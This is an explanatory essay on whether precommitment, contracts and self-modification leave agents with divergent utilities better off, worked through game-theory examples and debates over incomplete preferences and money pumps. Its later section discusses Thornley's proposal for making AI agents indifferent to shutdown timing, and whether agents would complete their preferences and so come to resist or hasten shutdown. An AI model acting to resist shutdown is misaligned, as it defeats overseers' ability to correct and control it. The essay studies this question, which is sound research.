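# Whether precommitment and self-modification among agents with divergent utilities are Pareto-improving

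## What it means for a commitment to leave everyone better off

In decision theory and game theory, a commitment is a step that an agent takes now to fix or narrow what it will do later. An agent is anything that has preferences and can act on them, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Commitments matter most where agents want different things and what each one gets depends on what the others do, as when two states sign an arms treaty. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves every party at least as well off and at least one better off. (A "weak" Pareto improvement need not make anyone better off.) A commitment that every party accepts freely is often a Pareto improvement, but whether it counts as one can depend on what one compares, when one compares it, and whose standards one uses.

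### Expected utility

Decision theorists measure how well off an agent is with utilities, numbers that record how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. Agents rarely know for certain what will follow from their acts, so the theory ranks acts by expected utility: the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an act A with possible outcomes o,

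EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home means getting wet (0) or walking dry and free (10), for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their ranking.

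Utilities can't be compared between agents, though. Doubling all of Alice's utilities, or adding seven to each, changes none of her choices, so a utility of 10 for Alice can't be equated with a utility of 10 for Bob. The Pareto test is appealing largely because it checks each agent's expected utility on that agent's own scale and never weighs Alice's gain against Bob's loss. The theory also doesn't assume that agents are selfish, since an agent can assign high utility to someone else's welfare.

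### Two games

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and the utility (or payoff) each receives from every combination of strategies. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. He also proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

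An equilibrium under this definition need not be good for anyone, and the standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who offers the same terms to two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Nash's paper includes a game with this structure, without the story, and the table uses its numbers. Player 1's utility comes first in each table cell.

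| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

Confessing gives a prisoner a payoff 9 higher than silence, whatever the other prisoner does. The payoff is 10 rather than 1 if the other stays silent, and −1 rather than −10 if the other confesses. Confessing therefore strictly dominates silence, so both confess and get −1, though both would prefer the 1 they would get from joint silence. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Moving from there to mutual silence is a Pareto improvement, but neither prisoner can bring it about alone. Ordinary trade can present the same problem. If Bill and Rose each want the other's cap, each does best by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both prefer the swap.

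The game of Chicken poses a different difficulty. Two drivers race toward each other, and each can Dare (drive straight on) or Swerve. These utilities come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*:

| Chicken | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

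Neither strategy dominates in this game, because the best reply to Daring is to Swerve and the best reply to Swerving is to Dare. There are two equilibria in which one driver Dares and the other Swerves, and each driver prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, each driver Dares with probability 1/6 and they crash with probability 1/36. Daring and Swerving then have the same expected payoff, 8/3 (about 2.67), so neither driver can gain by changing strategy.

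### Precommitment, contract and self-modification

A precommitment removes or penalises some of an agent's own later choices. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, an essay on the mathematics of agency, describes an agent that precommits as in effect replacing itself with a weaker agent that has fewer options. A contract is an enforceable set of commitments that each party accepts in exchange for the others'. In Nash's account, an umpire enforces the contract; games without binding agreements are called "non-cooperative". Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own preferences or decision rule.

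A contract, a precommitment, and a self-modification can each make silence a prisoner's dominant choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the prisoners sign a contract that fines anyone who confesses, and the fine lowers utility by more than 9 units. Silence then dominates confession for both, and neither ever pays the fine. Without a contract, a prisoner could precommit by posting the same sum as a bond, or self-modify by coming to dislike informing by more than 9 units. The contract adds reciprocity. A prisoner who binds only themselves ends up with −10, because the other is still free to confess.

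Expected utility depends on utilities and probabilities, so if an agent's original utilities are held fixed, these steps can change it only by changing how likely each outcome is. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) therefore treats contracts, precommitment and self-modification alike, as ways to shift probability from outcomes that the parties like less to outcomes that they like more. Some of the shift may come through other people's choices. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, which makes the other driver much more likely to swerve. The economist Thomas Schelling put this advantage at the centre of the theory of bargaining.

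### Four choices that fix the yardstick

To say that such a shift leaves everyone better off, one has to settle four things.

Whether a commitment leaves everyone better off must be judged against the default, which is what would happen without the commitment. The default can differ from the status quo, though the two are easily confused. In the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners are silent before the prosecutor returns, but the default is that both confess.

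Whether a commitment leaves everyone better off also depends on when the gains are measured. Ex ante means before chance events play out, and ex post means after. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and has no fire has lost the premium ex post, but may well have gained ex ante, when a fire was still possible. Requiring every party to gain in every event would rule out most insurance and nearly every bet, so the usual standard is expected utility, which is measured ex ante. This standard is easier to meet, but a party who loses ex post may not find it persuasive.

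If the parties disagree about probabilities, each may expect to gain from a step that could not benefit both under any single set of beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6 (the paper puts it at 85 percent). The two men's chances cannot both be that high. The duel is therefore a Pareto improvement when each man's expected utility is calculated from his own beliefs, but under any shared belief at least one of them expects to be worse off. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the men's unanimity is no argument for the duel, because it results from opposed tastes and opposed beliefs cancelling out. They do not conclude that a third party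 should forbid it.

The last choice is whose utilities count. This matters when a deal between two parties can hurt a third. It also matters when a single agent changes its own preferences, because it may rank outcomes differently afterward. Judging by the new preferences makes the test too easy, since an agent could pass just by coming to prefer whatever was going to happen anyway. Wentworth and Lorell call self-modification an improvement only where the agent does better by its original preferences. That is the sensible standard for an agent deciding whether to change, because those are the preferences it has when it decides.

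### An agreement that passes and one that might

A binding agreement to stay silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves everyone better off however one makes these choices, provided that the players are the only parties counted, since a prosecutor who wanted two convictions does worse. Confessing is the dominant strategy, so without the agreement both players confess and get −1 each, and with it they get 1 each. No chance event intervenes, so the agreement is an improvement both ex ante and ex post. A prisoner who thought the other might stay silent anyway could hope to confess and collect 10, but would expect to do better without the agreement only if he put the chance of that silence above 2/11, about 18 percent. That is a lot to expect when confessing is better for the other prisoner in every case. If the prisoners instead reach silence by acquiring a distaste for informing, they do better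 by both their old utilities and their new ones.

In Chicken, an equally natural agreement is to toss a fair coin and have the loser swerve. Each driver's expected payoff is then (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the drivers would have done otherwise.

| Default | Utilities without the toss | Expected change from the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | +12, +12 |
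| Each Dares with probability 1/6 | 2.67, 2.67 | +0.33, +0.33 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 Dares, Player 2 Swerves | 5, 1 | −2, +2 |

If the drivers would otherwise crash, the toss passes both ex ante and ex post, since even the loser gets 1 instead of −9. If they would otherwise randomise, the toss still passes ex ante, but only because it prevents the crash, replacing a 1/36 chance of −9 with a 1/36 chance of a payoff that averages 3. It often fails ex post, because in 25 cases out of 36 both drivers would have swerved and received 3 each, while the loser of the toss gets 1. If both would have swerved for certain, the toss doesn't change either driver's expected payoff. If Player 1 would have Dared while Player 2 gave way, the toss transfers expected utility from Player 1 to Player 2, so Player 1 has good reason to refuse.

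Enforcement is less of a problem here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because once the coin has landed, a loser who expects the winner to Dare does best by swerving, even without enforcement. The obstacle is agreeing on the default. A driver who plans to Dare and is more than 6/7 sure that the other will swerve expects a payoff above 3, and so will turn the coin down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that both drivers can be in this position at once, and that each also has an incentive to feign such confidence.

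### Agreeing to a step and gaining from its availability

A Pareto improvement can fail to win agreement. Two overconfident drivers who refuse the coin flip and crash, for example, have turned down something that would have left both of them far better off. Less obviously, every party may agree to a step whenever the occasion arises and still be worse off because the step was available.

In its research agenda on bargaining, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, discusses agreements that make conflict less harmful without changing what anyone demands. Taken by itself, such an agreement helps all sides. But parties who expect it may open with higher demands because they have less to fear from a breakdown, much as insured people may take less care. A party that anticipates this may decline to take part.

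A small change to Chicken illustrates the worry. Suppose a referee has a device that can stop the cars just short of a collision if both drivers consent, and that this outcome is worth 0 to each. Once both have Dared, both will consent, since 0 is better than −9. But the drivers know this before they set off, so Daring is less dangerous. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each now Dares with probability 2/3 instead of 1/6. They need the device four times in nine, and each driver's expected utility falls from 2.67 to 1.67. Using the device is a Pareto improvement when judged from the moment before impact, but having it available makes both drivers worse off when judged from the start of the race. If one driver was certain to swerve anyway, the device changes nothing.

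## A randomised contract between two parties with vetoes

A coin toss can settle which driver gives way in Chicken, and chance can also help two parties who are stuck because each can block what the other wants. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such parties can both gain from a contract that uses a lottery to decide which of their vetoes they give up. The argument assumes favourable conditions, in which the parties can enforce the contract, they expect the same opportunities to come along, and nobody else has a stake in the result.

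### Stuck between toppings

In this example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. From best to worst, John ranks the other toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, while David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Occasionally someone offers to replace their pizza with a different one. Under their veto rule, they accept only if both prefer the new pizza.

If they hold mushroom, they will accept pepperoni. But John vetoes any trade to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade away from it, so the pair keeps what it has when offered either trade.

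This is not indifference. If the pair were indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, a single utility function for the pair would have to give the two the same number. It would also have to give anchovy and pepperoni the same number, and so mushroom and pepperoni as well, yet both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Philosophers call a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options a preferential gap, and they call preferences with at least one such gap incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell define *strong incompleteness* by three outcomes A, B and C such that

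- the group prefers B to A, and
- it has no preference between A and C, or between B and C.

Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

Wentworth once thought such gaps harmless. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he modelled markets, and more speculatively human minds, as committees whose members must all agree to any change. No series of trades can leave such a committee worse off than it started, because it never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off. Nate Soares objected, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), that a committee can avoid every loss and still miss gains. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so they get nothing. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers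 overall and could give one to Bob.

Soares then removes the side payment. Alice and Bob know they will get one of two offers with equal probability. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, and the other gives Bob a million dollars and costs Alice one dollar. Without a prior agreement, whoever stands to lose a dollar would veto the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain $499,999.50, although one of them will certainly end up a dollar poorer. The pizza contract extends this idea to cases where the two sacrifices differ in size and frequency.

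### The contract and its numbers

Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni. Each promise alone hurts the person who makes it. But John's promise leads to more anchovy and David's leads to less, so if the two effects are equal, the net result is less mushroom and more pepperoni, which they both prefer.

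The effects need not be equal. Suppose that on a given evening the pair has a 0.4 chance of holding mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 0.6 chance of holding anchovy and being offered pepperoni. They get no other offers. John's utilities are 2 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 0 for anchovy. David's are 10 for anchovy, 1 for pepperoni and 0 for mushroom, so he could lose a lot by giving up his veto.

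| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Only John waives | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Only David waives | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Both waive | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| John waives, David waives with probability 2/3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

If both waive their vetoes with certainty, John gains 0.8 and David loses 1.4, so David won't sign. David loses because his trade comes up more often than John's, and the pair ends up with less anchovy than before. Any contract that helps both of them must include a lottery.

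Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. As soon as the two have signed, a random draw determines whether each waiver takes effect. If John waives with probability p and David with probability q, their expected gains are

John: 1.2q − 0.4p

David: 4p − 5.4q

John's waiver adds 0.4p to the probability of anchovy, and David's removes 0.6q. These changes cancel when q is two-thirds of p. So if John waives for certain and David waives with probability 2/3, the probability of anchovy stays at 0.6, a probability of 0.4 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and each man gains 0.4.

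This contract doesn't depend on the particular utilities. Because the probability of anchovy is the same with and without the contract, it drops out of the comparison, and each party's gain is

0.4 × (utility of pepperoni − utility of mushroom)

which is positive for anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom. David could value anchovy at 10 or at 10,000. That is a considerable advantage in practice, since the parties don't have to reveal how strongly they feel or trust each other's reports. They do have to agree on how often each offer will come, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that parties with different beliefs might find no pair of probabilities attractive to both.

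Legislators strike similar bargains when they trade votes, but those don't always turn out as well. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) notes that cases where vote trading harms a group, sometimes producing a Pareto-inferior outcome, are as easy to construct as cases where it helps. Under majority rule, two legislators who swap votes can pass bills at the expense of colleagues who had no part in the swap, and if many pairs do this, the losses may exceed everyone's gains. John and David's contract avoids this problem because it affects only the two of them, and both have agreed to it.

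### Why suitable probabilities exist

The general argument needs only the three outcomes in the definition of strong incompleteness. Let p be the probability that the group starts accepting moves from A to C, and q the probability that it starts accepting moves from C to B. The frequency of C rises continuously with p and falls continuously with q. The next step is to set both probabilities to 1 and compare the frequency of C with its original value.

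If C has become rarer than it was without a contract, we keep p at 1 and lower q. At q = 0, C is more frequent than it was originally, and at q = 1 it is rarer. Its frequency changes continuously with q, so by the intermediate value theorem some q in between restores the original frequency exactly. In the example above, anchovy's frequency is 0.6 without a contract, 0.4 when both waive and 1 when only John does, so q = 2/3 restores it to 0.6. If C has instead become more frequent, we keep q at 1 and lower p.

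The method also works on Wentworth and Lorell's original version of the story, in which the pair gets three random offers. Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings they don't currently have. Under the veto rule, they finish with mushroom with probability 4/64, anchovy 9/64, pepperoni 14/64 and sausage 37/64. If both waive for certain, the probability of anchovy falls to 7/64. If only John waives, it rises to 13/64. If John waives for certain and David waives with probability 2/3, it returns to 9/64, with mushroom at 1/64, pepperoni at 17/64 and sausage still at 37/64. The original utilities put pepperoni one unit above mushroom for both men, so each gains 3/64, or about 0.05. The gain is small because the pair usually ends up with sausage even under the veto rule.

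Both kinds of offer must have some chance of occurring. If nobody will ever offer anchovy for mushroom, David would gain nothing from John's waiver in return for giving up his own veto.

Wentworth and Lorell draw a much larger conclusion from this argument, that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable under such contracts. A group with strongly incomplete preferences always has an improving contract available, so it has a reason to change. A group without strong incompleteness, they show, already behaves as if it had a utility function. Suppose it prefers X to Y and has no preference between Y and Z. It must then have some preference between X and Z, or the three would form a strongly incomplete set. It can't prefer Z to X, because it would then prefer Z to Y. So it prefers X to Z. "No preference" therefore works like a tie, and one can sort the outcomes into tied classes, rank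 the classes and number them.

The pizza contract removes the strong incompleteness whichever way the draw goes. If David waives his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni tie, and both rank above mushroom. But a utility function in this sense only ranks certain outcomes. It doesn't determine how the pair would choose among gambles, so the argument does not by itself make John and David a maximiser of *expected* utility.

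### What is left to bargain over

Keeping anchovy constant is not the only way for both to gain. If John is certain to waive, both gain whenever David waives with a probability between 1/3 and 20/27 (about 0.74). Raising the probability within this range helps John at David's expense. At 1/3, David gains 2.2 and John gains nothing, while at 20/27, John gains 0.49 and David gains nothing.

The value 2/3 always lies inside the range. The lower limit is 2/3 times the ratio of John's loss from getting anchovy instead of mushroom to his gain from getting pepperoni instead of anchovy. This ratio is below 1 because he prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The upper limit is 2/3 times the ratio of David's gain from getting anchovy instead of mushroom to his loss from getting pepperoni instead of anchovy. This ratio is above 1 because he also prefers pepperoni to mushroom. As both men approach indifference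 between mushroom and pepperoni, both limits approach 2/3, so it is the only value that is safe for every pair of utilities with these rankings.

A safe contract isn't necessarily fair, though. The two gains are equal, at 0.4 each, only because of the scales on which the men's utilities happen to be written. Nash's bargaining solution, a standard proposal for dividing such gains, picks the contract that maximises their product, and its choice doesn't depend on those scales. Here it has David waive with probability 29/54, about 0.54, which gives John a gain of 0.24 and David a gain of 1.1. Soares makes the related point that utility functions alone don't determine how agents should combine, and that one also has to know what each agent considers fair.

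Wentworth and Lorell concede that their argument still leaves the parties to bargain. If the parties can write any contract they like, and if a best contract exists instead of an endless series of slightly better ones, then "all we have left is a bargaining problem", and the parties stay with a dominated arrangement only if bargaining breaks down. Bargaining does break down, because either man may hold out for a better number, and refusing to sign leaves him no worse off than the default. The 2/3 contract removes one common excuse for refusing, that the other man may be lying about his tastes. Wentworth and Lorell also observe that where vetoes are blocking a joint gain, a third party could arrange the contract and charge for it.

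### Regret after the draw

The contract is a Pareto improvement ex ante, but not at any point after the draw. With probability 2/3, David has to waive his veto. John's expected utility is then 0.8 higher than under the default and David's is 1.4 lower, so David would prefer to cancel the contract. With probability 1/3, David keeps his veto. He is then 4 better off than under the default, while John, who has given up mushroom and will get only anchovy, is 0.4 worse off and would prefer to cancel. Changing the odds within the bargaining range changes how likely each man is to lose, but one of them always does.

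Unlike the loser of the coin toss in Chicken, the losing party here gains by breaking the deal and using its veto again. Delaying the draw until someone offers pepperoni doesn't help, because David, holding anchovy with a 2/3 chance of losing it, then expects to lose 6 units and wants to leave the deal before the draw. The penalty has to be large enough to deter each party when breaking the deal is most tempting, which is when the offer is on the table. David's fine must therefore be worth more than 9 units to him, and John's more than 1 to him.

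Insurance between neighbours has the same problem, because once the harvest is in, a farmer who promised to help a less lucky neighbour would rather keep the grain. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, modelled households that make such promises with no court to enforce them. A household that breaks its promise loses all future insurance and may suffer social penalties, so it pays only if those losses outweigh what it would gain by not paying. Using data from three Indian villages, they found that this model predicted household consumption better than a model of full risk sharing. It explained how consumption moved with income, but explained the distribution of consumption across households less well. Real communities therefore seem to obtain some, but not all, of the ex ante gain without formal enforcement.

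The same reasoning applies to John and David if they face the same situation every evening, make a fresh draw each time, and return to the veto rule for good if either breaks the agreement. Under the 2/3 contract, David has to give up 9 units now to gain 0.4 on each later evening, which he will do only if he values each evening at least 96 percent as much as the one before it. For John, who has only 1 unit at stake, 71 percent is enough. If David waives half the time instead of two-thirds, his gain per evening rises to 1.3 and John's falls to 0.2, and the agreement holds as long as both value each evening at least 87 percent as much as the last. The party with the greater temptation to cheat has to get more of the gain, so although the 2/3 contract is safe, it may not be the right choice without outside enforcement.

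Repetition also lets the parties replace the lottery with a tally in which David owes John one waiver for every waiver John has made. Over each completed pair of trades, John loses 1 and gains 2, while David gains 10 and loses 9, so both end up 1 ahead without having to forecast how often each offer will come. But David is tempted to default while he still owes a waiver. Ligon and colleagues describe village loans that work similarly, with no written records and an understanding that a lender may delay or forgive repayment. In their model, letting today's transfer depend on past transfers makes more insurance possible than treating each season separately.

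### Foresight and knock-on effects

John and David think about future trades when they sign the contract, but when an offer arrives they compare only the pizza they have with the pizza on offer. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. They suggest that it makes sense where a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution, shapes the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Otherwise the parties should also look ahead when they trade.

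Two parties can need a contract even if they look ahead. Suppose the pair holds mushroom and knows that it will be offered anchovy and, if it accepts, can then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Both would rather finish with pepperoni than with mushroom. But John foresees that David would veto the second trade, so John vetoes the first and they eat mushroom. A binding promise from David to allow the second trade fixes this without a lottery. They finish with pepperoni for certain, and each is 1 unit better off ex post. A single agent with a preferential gap, by contrast, doesn't face another party's veto, and Sami Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that it can avoid dominated choices by planning ahead.

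Looking ahead does make it harder to calculate what each pizza is worth. Wentworth and Lorell imagine many vegetarians who will swap a sausage pizza for a mushroom one. Mushroom then has instrumental value, as a route to something better, on top of the pleasure of eating it. A contract that ignores this can leave both parties worse off. Suppose that, on the evening with the 0.4 and 0.6 chances, a vegetarian has a one in two chance of turning up whenever the pair still has mushroom after the evening's offer, and that sausage is worth 4 to John and 12 to David. Without a contract, John's expected utility is now 1 and David's is 8.4. The 2/3 contract still gives them 0.8 and 6.4, because under it they never keep a mushroom pizza long enough to meet a vegetarian. The contract leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged, as intended, but both are worse off because some of the probability that went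 to pepperoni came from sausage.

Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to apply the argument to instrumental values. A mushroom pizza with an even chance of becoming sausage is worth 2.5 to John and 6 to David, more than pepperoni is worth to either. Moving probability from mushroom to pepperoni then benefits neither, and no choice of waiver probabilities benefits both. If the chance of a vegetarian is only 1 in 20, mushroom is worth 1.15 to John and 0.6 to David, so pepperoni is still better for both. The 2/3 contract then gains John 0.34 and David 0.16. The remedy therefore works if the parties get the values right.

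Those values change, however. A mushroom pizza loses its instrumental value as the evening runs out, or all at once if the vegetarians go home. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that the parties commit to a policy for what to do as circumstances and information change, rather than to a fixed ranking of toppings. Such a policy is harder to write and gives the parties more to argue about. If John may keep his veto whenever vegetarians are likely to come, he has a reason to predict that many will, and David has a reason to doubt that any will.

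## Whether an agent with incomplete preferences has reason to complete them

A single agent can be stuck in the same way as John and David. Many people have no preference between some career as an accountant and some career as a clown, and would still have none if the accountant's salary were a dollar higher. Decision theorists can model an agent with such preferential gaps as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The equivalent of the pizza contract is then a precommitment or self-modification that closes some of the gaps. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an agent that can change itself has a standing reason to close them.

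The question matters to a proposal for AI safety. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) suggests training AI agents to have a preferential gap between any two futures in which they shut down at different times, so that they never give anything up to delay or hasten shutdown. The proposal fails if agents complete their preferences. An agent with complete preferences that prefers a long run earning $2 to a long run earning $1 can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one of them, so it must have a preference between the short run and the other.

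### Trading through a gap

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off, by its own preferences, than it could have been for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Philosophers use such examples to argue that the preferences involved are irrational. This is harder to argue for preferences with gaps than for circular ones, because an agent with a gap is free to choose either way.

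Thornley's example of a gap is an agent that judges careers by love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. A committee of two can represent this agent, with one member giving money a weight of 0.6 and love 0.4, and the other reversing the weights.

| Career | Love | Money | Score if money counts more | Score if love counts more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
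| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The agent prefers A+ to A, since both scores are higher. It has a gap between B and each of the others.

Suppose the agent has career A. An employer offers it B instead, and if it accepts, a second employer will offer A+ in exchange for B. Under the veto rule, the agent turns down B because the member who cares more about money ranks it below A. The agent therefore keeps A, although both members prefer A+ to A and it could have reached A+ in two steps.

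Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the problem is the short-sighted veto rule, not the gap in the agent's preferences. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

In the example, the agent can keep A, take B and stop, or take B and then A+. It rejects keeping A, because A+ is better on both scores, and ends up with B or A+. Since it has no chance of ending up with A, a contract can't shift any probability from A to A+. The agent's preferences are still incomplete, however. It may choose either option when offered only A and B, or only A+ and B, but it always chooses A+ over A, and no single utility function produces that pattern.

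Foresight also protects the agent from losses. If the second employer offered A−, a slightly worse version of A, a careless agent might swap A for B and then B for A−. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley suggests a policy that prevents this, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. He shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and that the agent foresees the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A to choose between B and C. At least one of these is not worse than A, or the agent would have kept A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C, which would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would be worse than A too, and the agent would have kept A.

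### Who would want the contract?

Thornley argues from this that a far-sighted agent has no use for a contract, because it already avoids dominated results, and that missing out on A+ gives a short-sighted agent no reason to change. The short-sighted agent may well miss out, but it doesn't know that A+ was ever within reach.

That leaves the case Wentworth and Lorell mention themselves, in which a far-sighted designer shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that the designer may do well to complete the agent's preferences, but only if some money pumps are likelier than others. He imagines two that are equally likely. In the A+ pump, an agent that chooses B can later swap it for A+. In the B+ pump, an agent that chooses A can later swap it for B+, a slightly better version of B. The agent can't tell which pump it is in, and chooses A with probability p. It gets a dominated result if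 it chooses A in the A+ pump or B in the B+ pump, and the chance of this is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

A designer who makes the agent always choose A, or always choose B, changes p but not the total. If the A+ pump has probability 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, always choosing B lowers the chance of a dominated result to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, which also lets it use the Caprice Rule.

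The example is less damaging to Wentworth and Lorell than it looks, because a designer can commit the agent to more than its opening choice. Suppose the agent tosses a coin between A and B and then, following the veto rule, refuses any later swap. It gets A half the time and B half the time, averaging 5 on each score. If the designer instead makes it accept the later swaps, it gets A, A+, B and B+ a quarter of the time each. The chance of a dominated result is still 0.5, but if B+ offers 11 units of love, both average scores rise to 5.25. The designer has turned the gap between A and B into indifference, so that a small improvement to either decides the choice. This is a way of completing the agent's preferences, and both members of the committee gain from it. Thornley's argument is therefore much stronger for agents that can plan for themselves than for agents that rely on someone else to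 plan for them.

### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

Wentworth replied that the Caprice Rule requires more than general foresight, because the agent also has to know which trades it will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, the two don't yet know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy. He argued that small decision trees with every offer marked on them are a poor model of the world.

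Thornley's answer is to treat the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that an agent that takes B will later have the chance to swap it for A+, and the agent expects to accept with probability q. Taking B then amounts to a lottery that gives

- A+ with probability 0.5q, and
- B with probability 1 − 0.5q.

The agent can compare this lottery with A just as it compares careers. If it prefers one, it chooses that one. If it has a gap, neither choice is dominated. With the scores above and q = 1, the lottery is worth 5.3 to the member who cares more about money and 5.2 to the other, while A is worth 6 to the first and 4 to the second, so the agent has a gap and may keep A.

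This can seem too lenient, because the lottery would give the agent A+ half the time and B, which it doesn't consider worse than A, the other half. Whether the agent should take the lottery depends on whether one accepts a principle that rules out only statewise dominated options or one that also rules out statewise pseudodominated options. One lottery *statewise dominates* another if its result is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. It *statewise pseudodominates* the other if, in each case, its result is either at least as good or separated from the other's by a gap, and in at least one case it is better. The lottery over A+ and B pseudodominates A but doesn't dominate it, because the agent has a gap between B and A.

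Thornley expects advanced agents to prefer an option that dominates another, but not always to prefer one that merely pseudodominates another. If they always preferred pseudodominating options, their preferences would form a cycle. The table shows four options whose results depend on a coin toss.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

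Option 1 pseudodominates option 2, because B is better than B− and there is a gap between B and A+. For similar reasons, option 2 pseudodominates option 3, option 3 pseudodominates option 4, and option 4 pseudodominates option 1. An agent that always preferred the pseudodominating option would be as easy to exploit as the professor.

The appeal of pseudodominance is misleading because an outcome that is "not worse" for the agent can still be worse for a member of the committee. The member who cares more about money loses 2 points whenever the agent gets B instead of A and gains only 0.6 when it gets A+, so that member has good reason to object.

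Arbitrary choice can still leave an agent worse off in another way. Suppose a career C offers 5.5 units of love and 5.5 of money, and so scores 5.5 with both members. The agent has a gap between each pair of A, B and C, so the Caprice Rule allows all three. But an agent that tosses a coin between A and B expects only 5 on each score, so both members would rather commit to C. This is true even though the agent has perfect foresight and no single career is dominated. The agent therefore has a reason to precommit, which comes from how it settles its gaps.

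Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adopts an assumption that rules this out. He argues that an agent with no preference among several options won't pay to change their probabilities. For example, someone with no preference among five flavours of ice cream won't bribe the server to rig the wheel that decides which one they get. The assumption is plausible for ice cream but less plausible for the three careers, where both members of the committee would pay a little to swap the coin toss for C. So an agent that satisfies Thornley's assumption can't be a committee of expected-utility maximisers that always acts when its members agree.

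### How far gaps can close

Another worry about the Caprice Rule is that it may still complete the agent's preferences, only more slowly. Each time the agent turns down an option, it rules out some later choices, and after enough refusals it might behave exactly like an agent with a utility function. Thornley granted that this drift, called trammelling, could happen, though perhaps only after a very long time or never.

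In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen sets out to show how far it can go. The essay proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which works in two steps:

- Among the plans still open, the agent eliminates any that is worse than another. It also eliminates any plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has eliminated.
- If several plans remain, it avoids any that was already worse than another plan at an earlier point.

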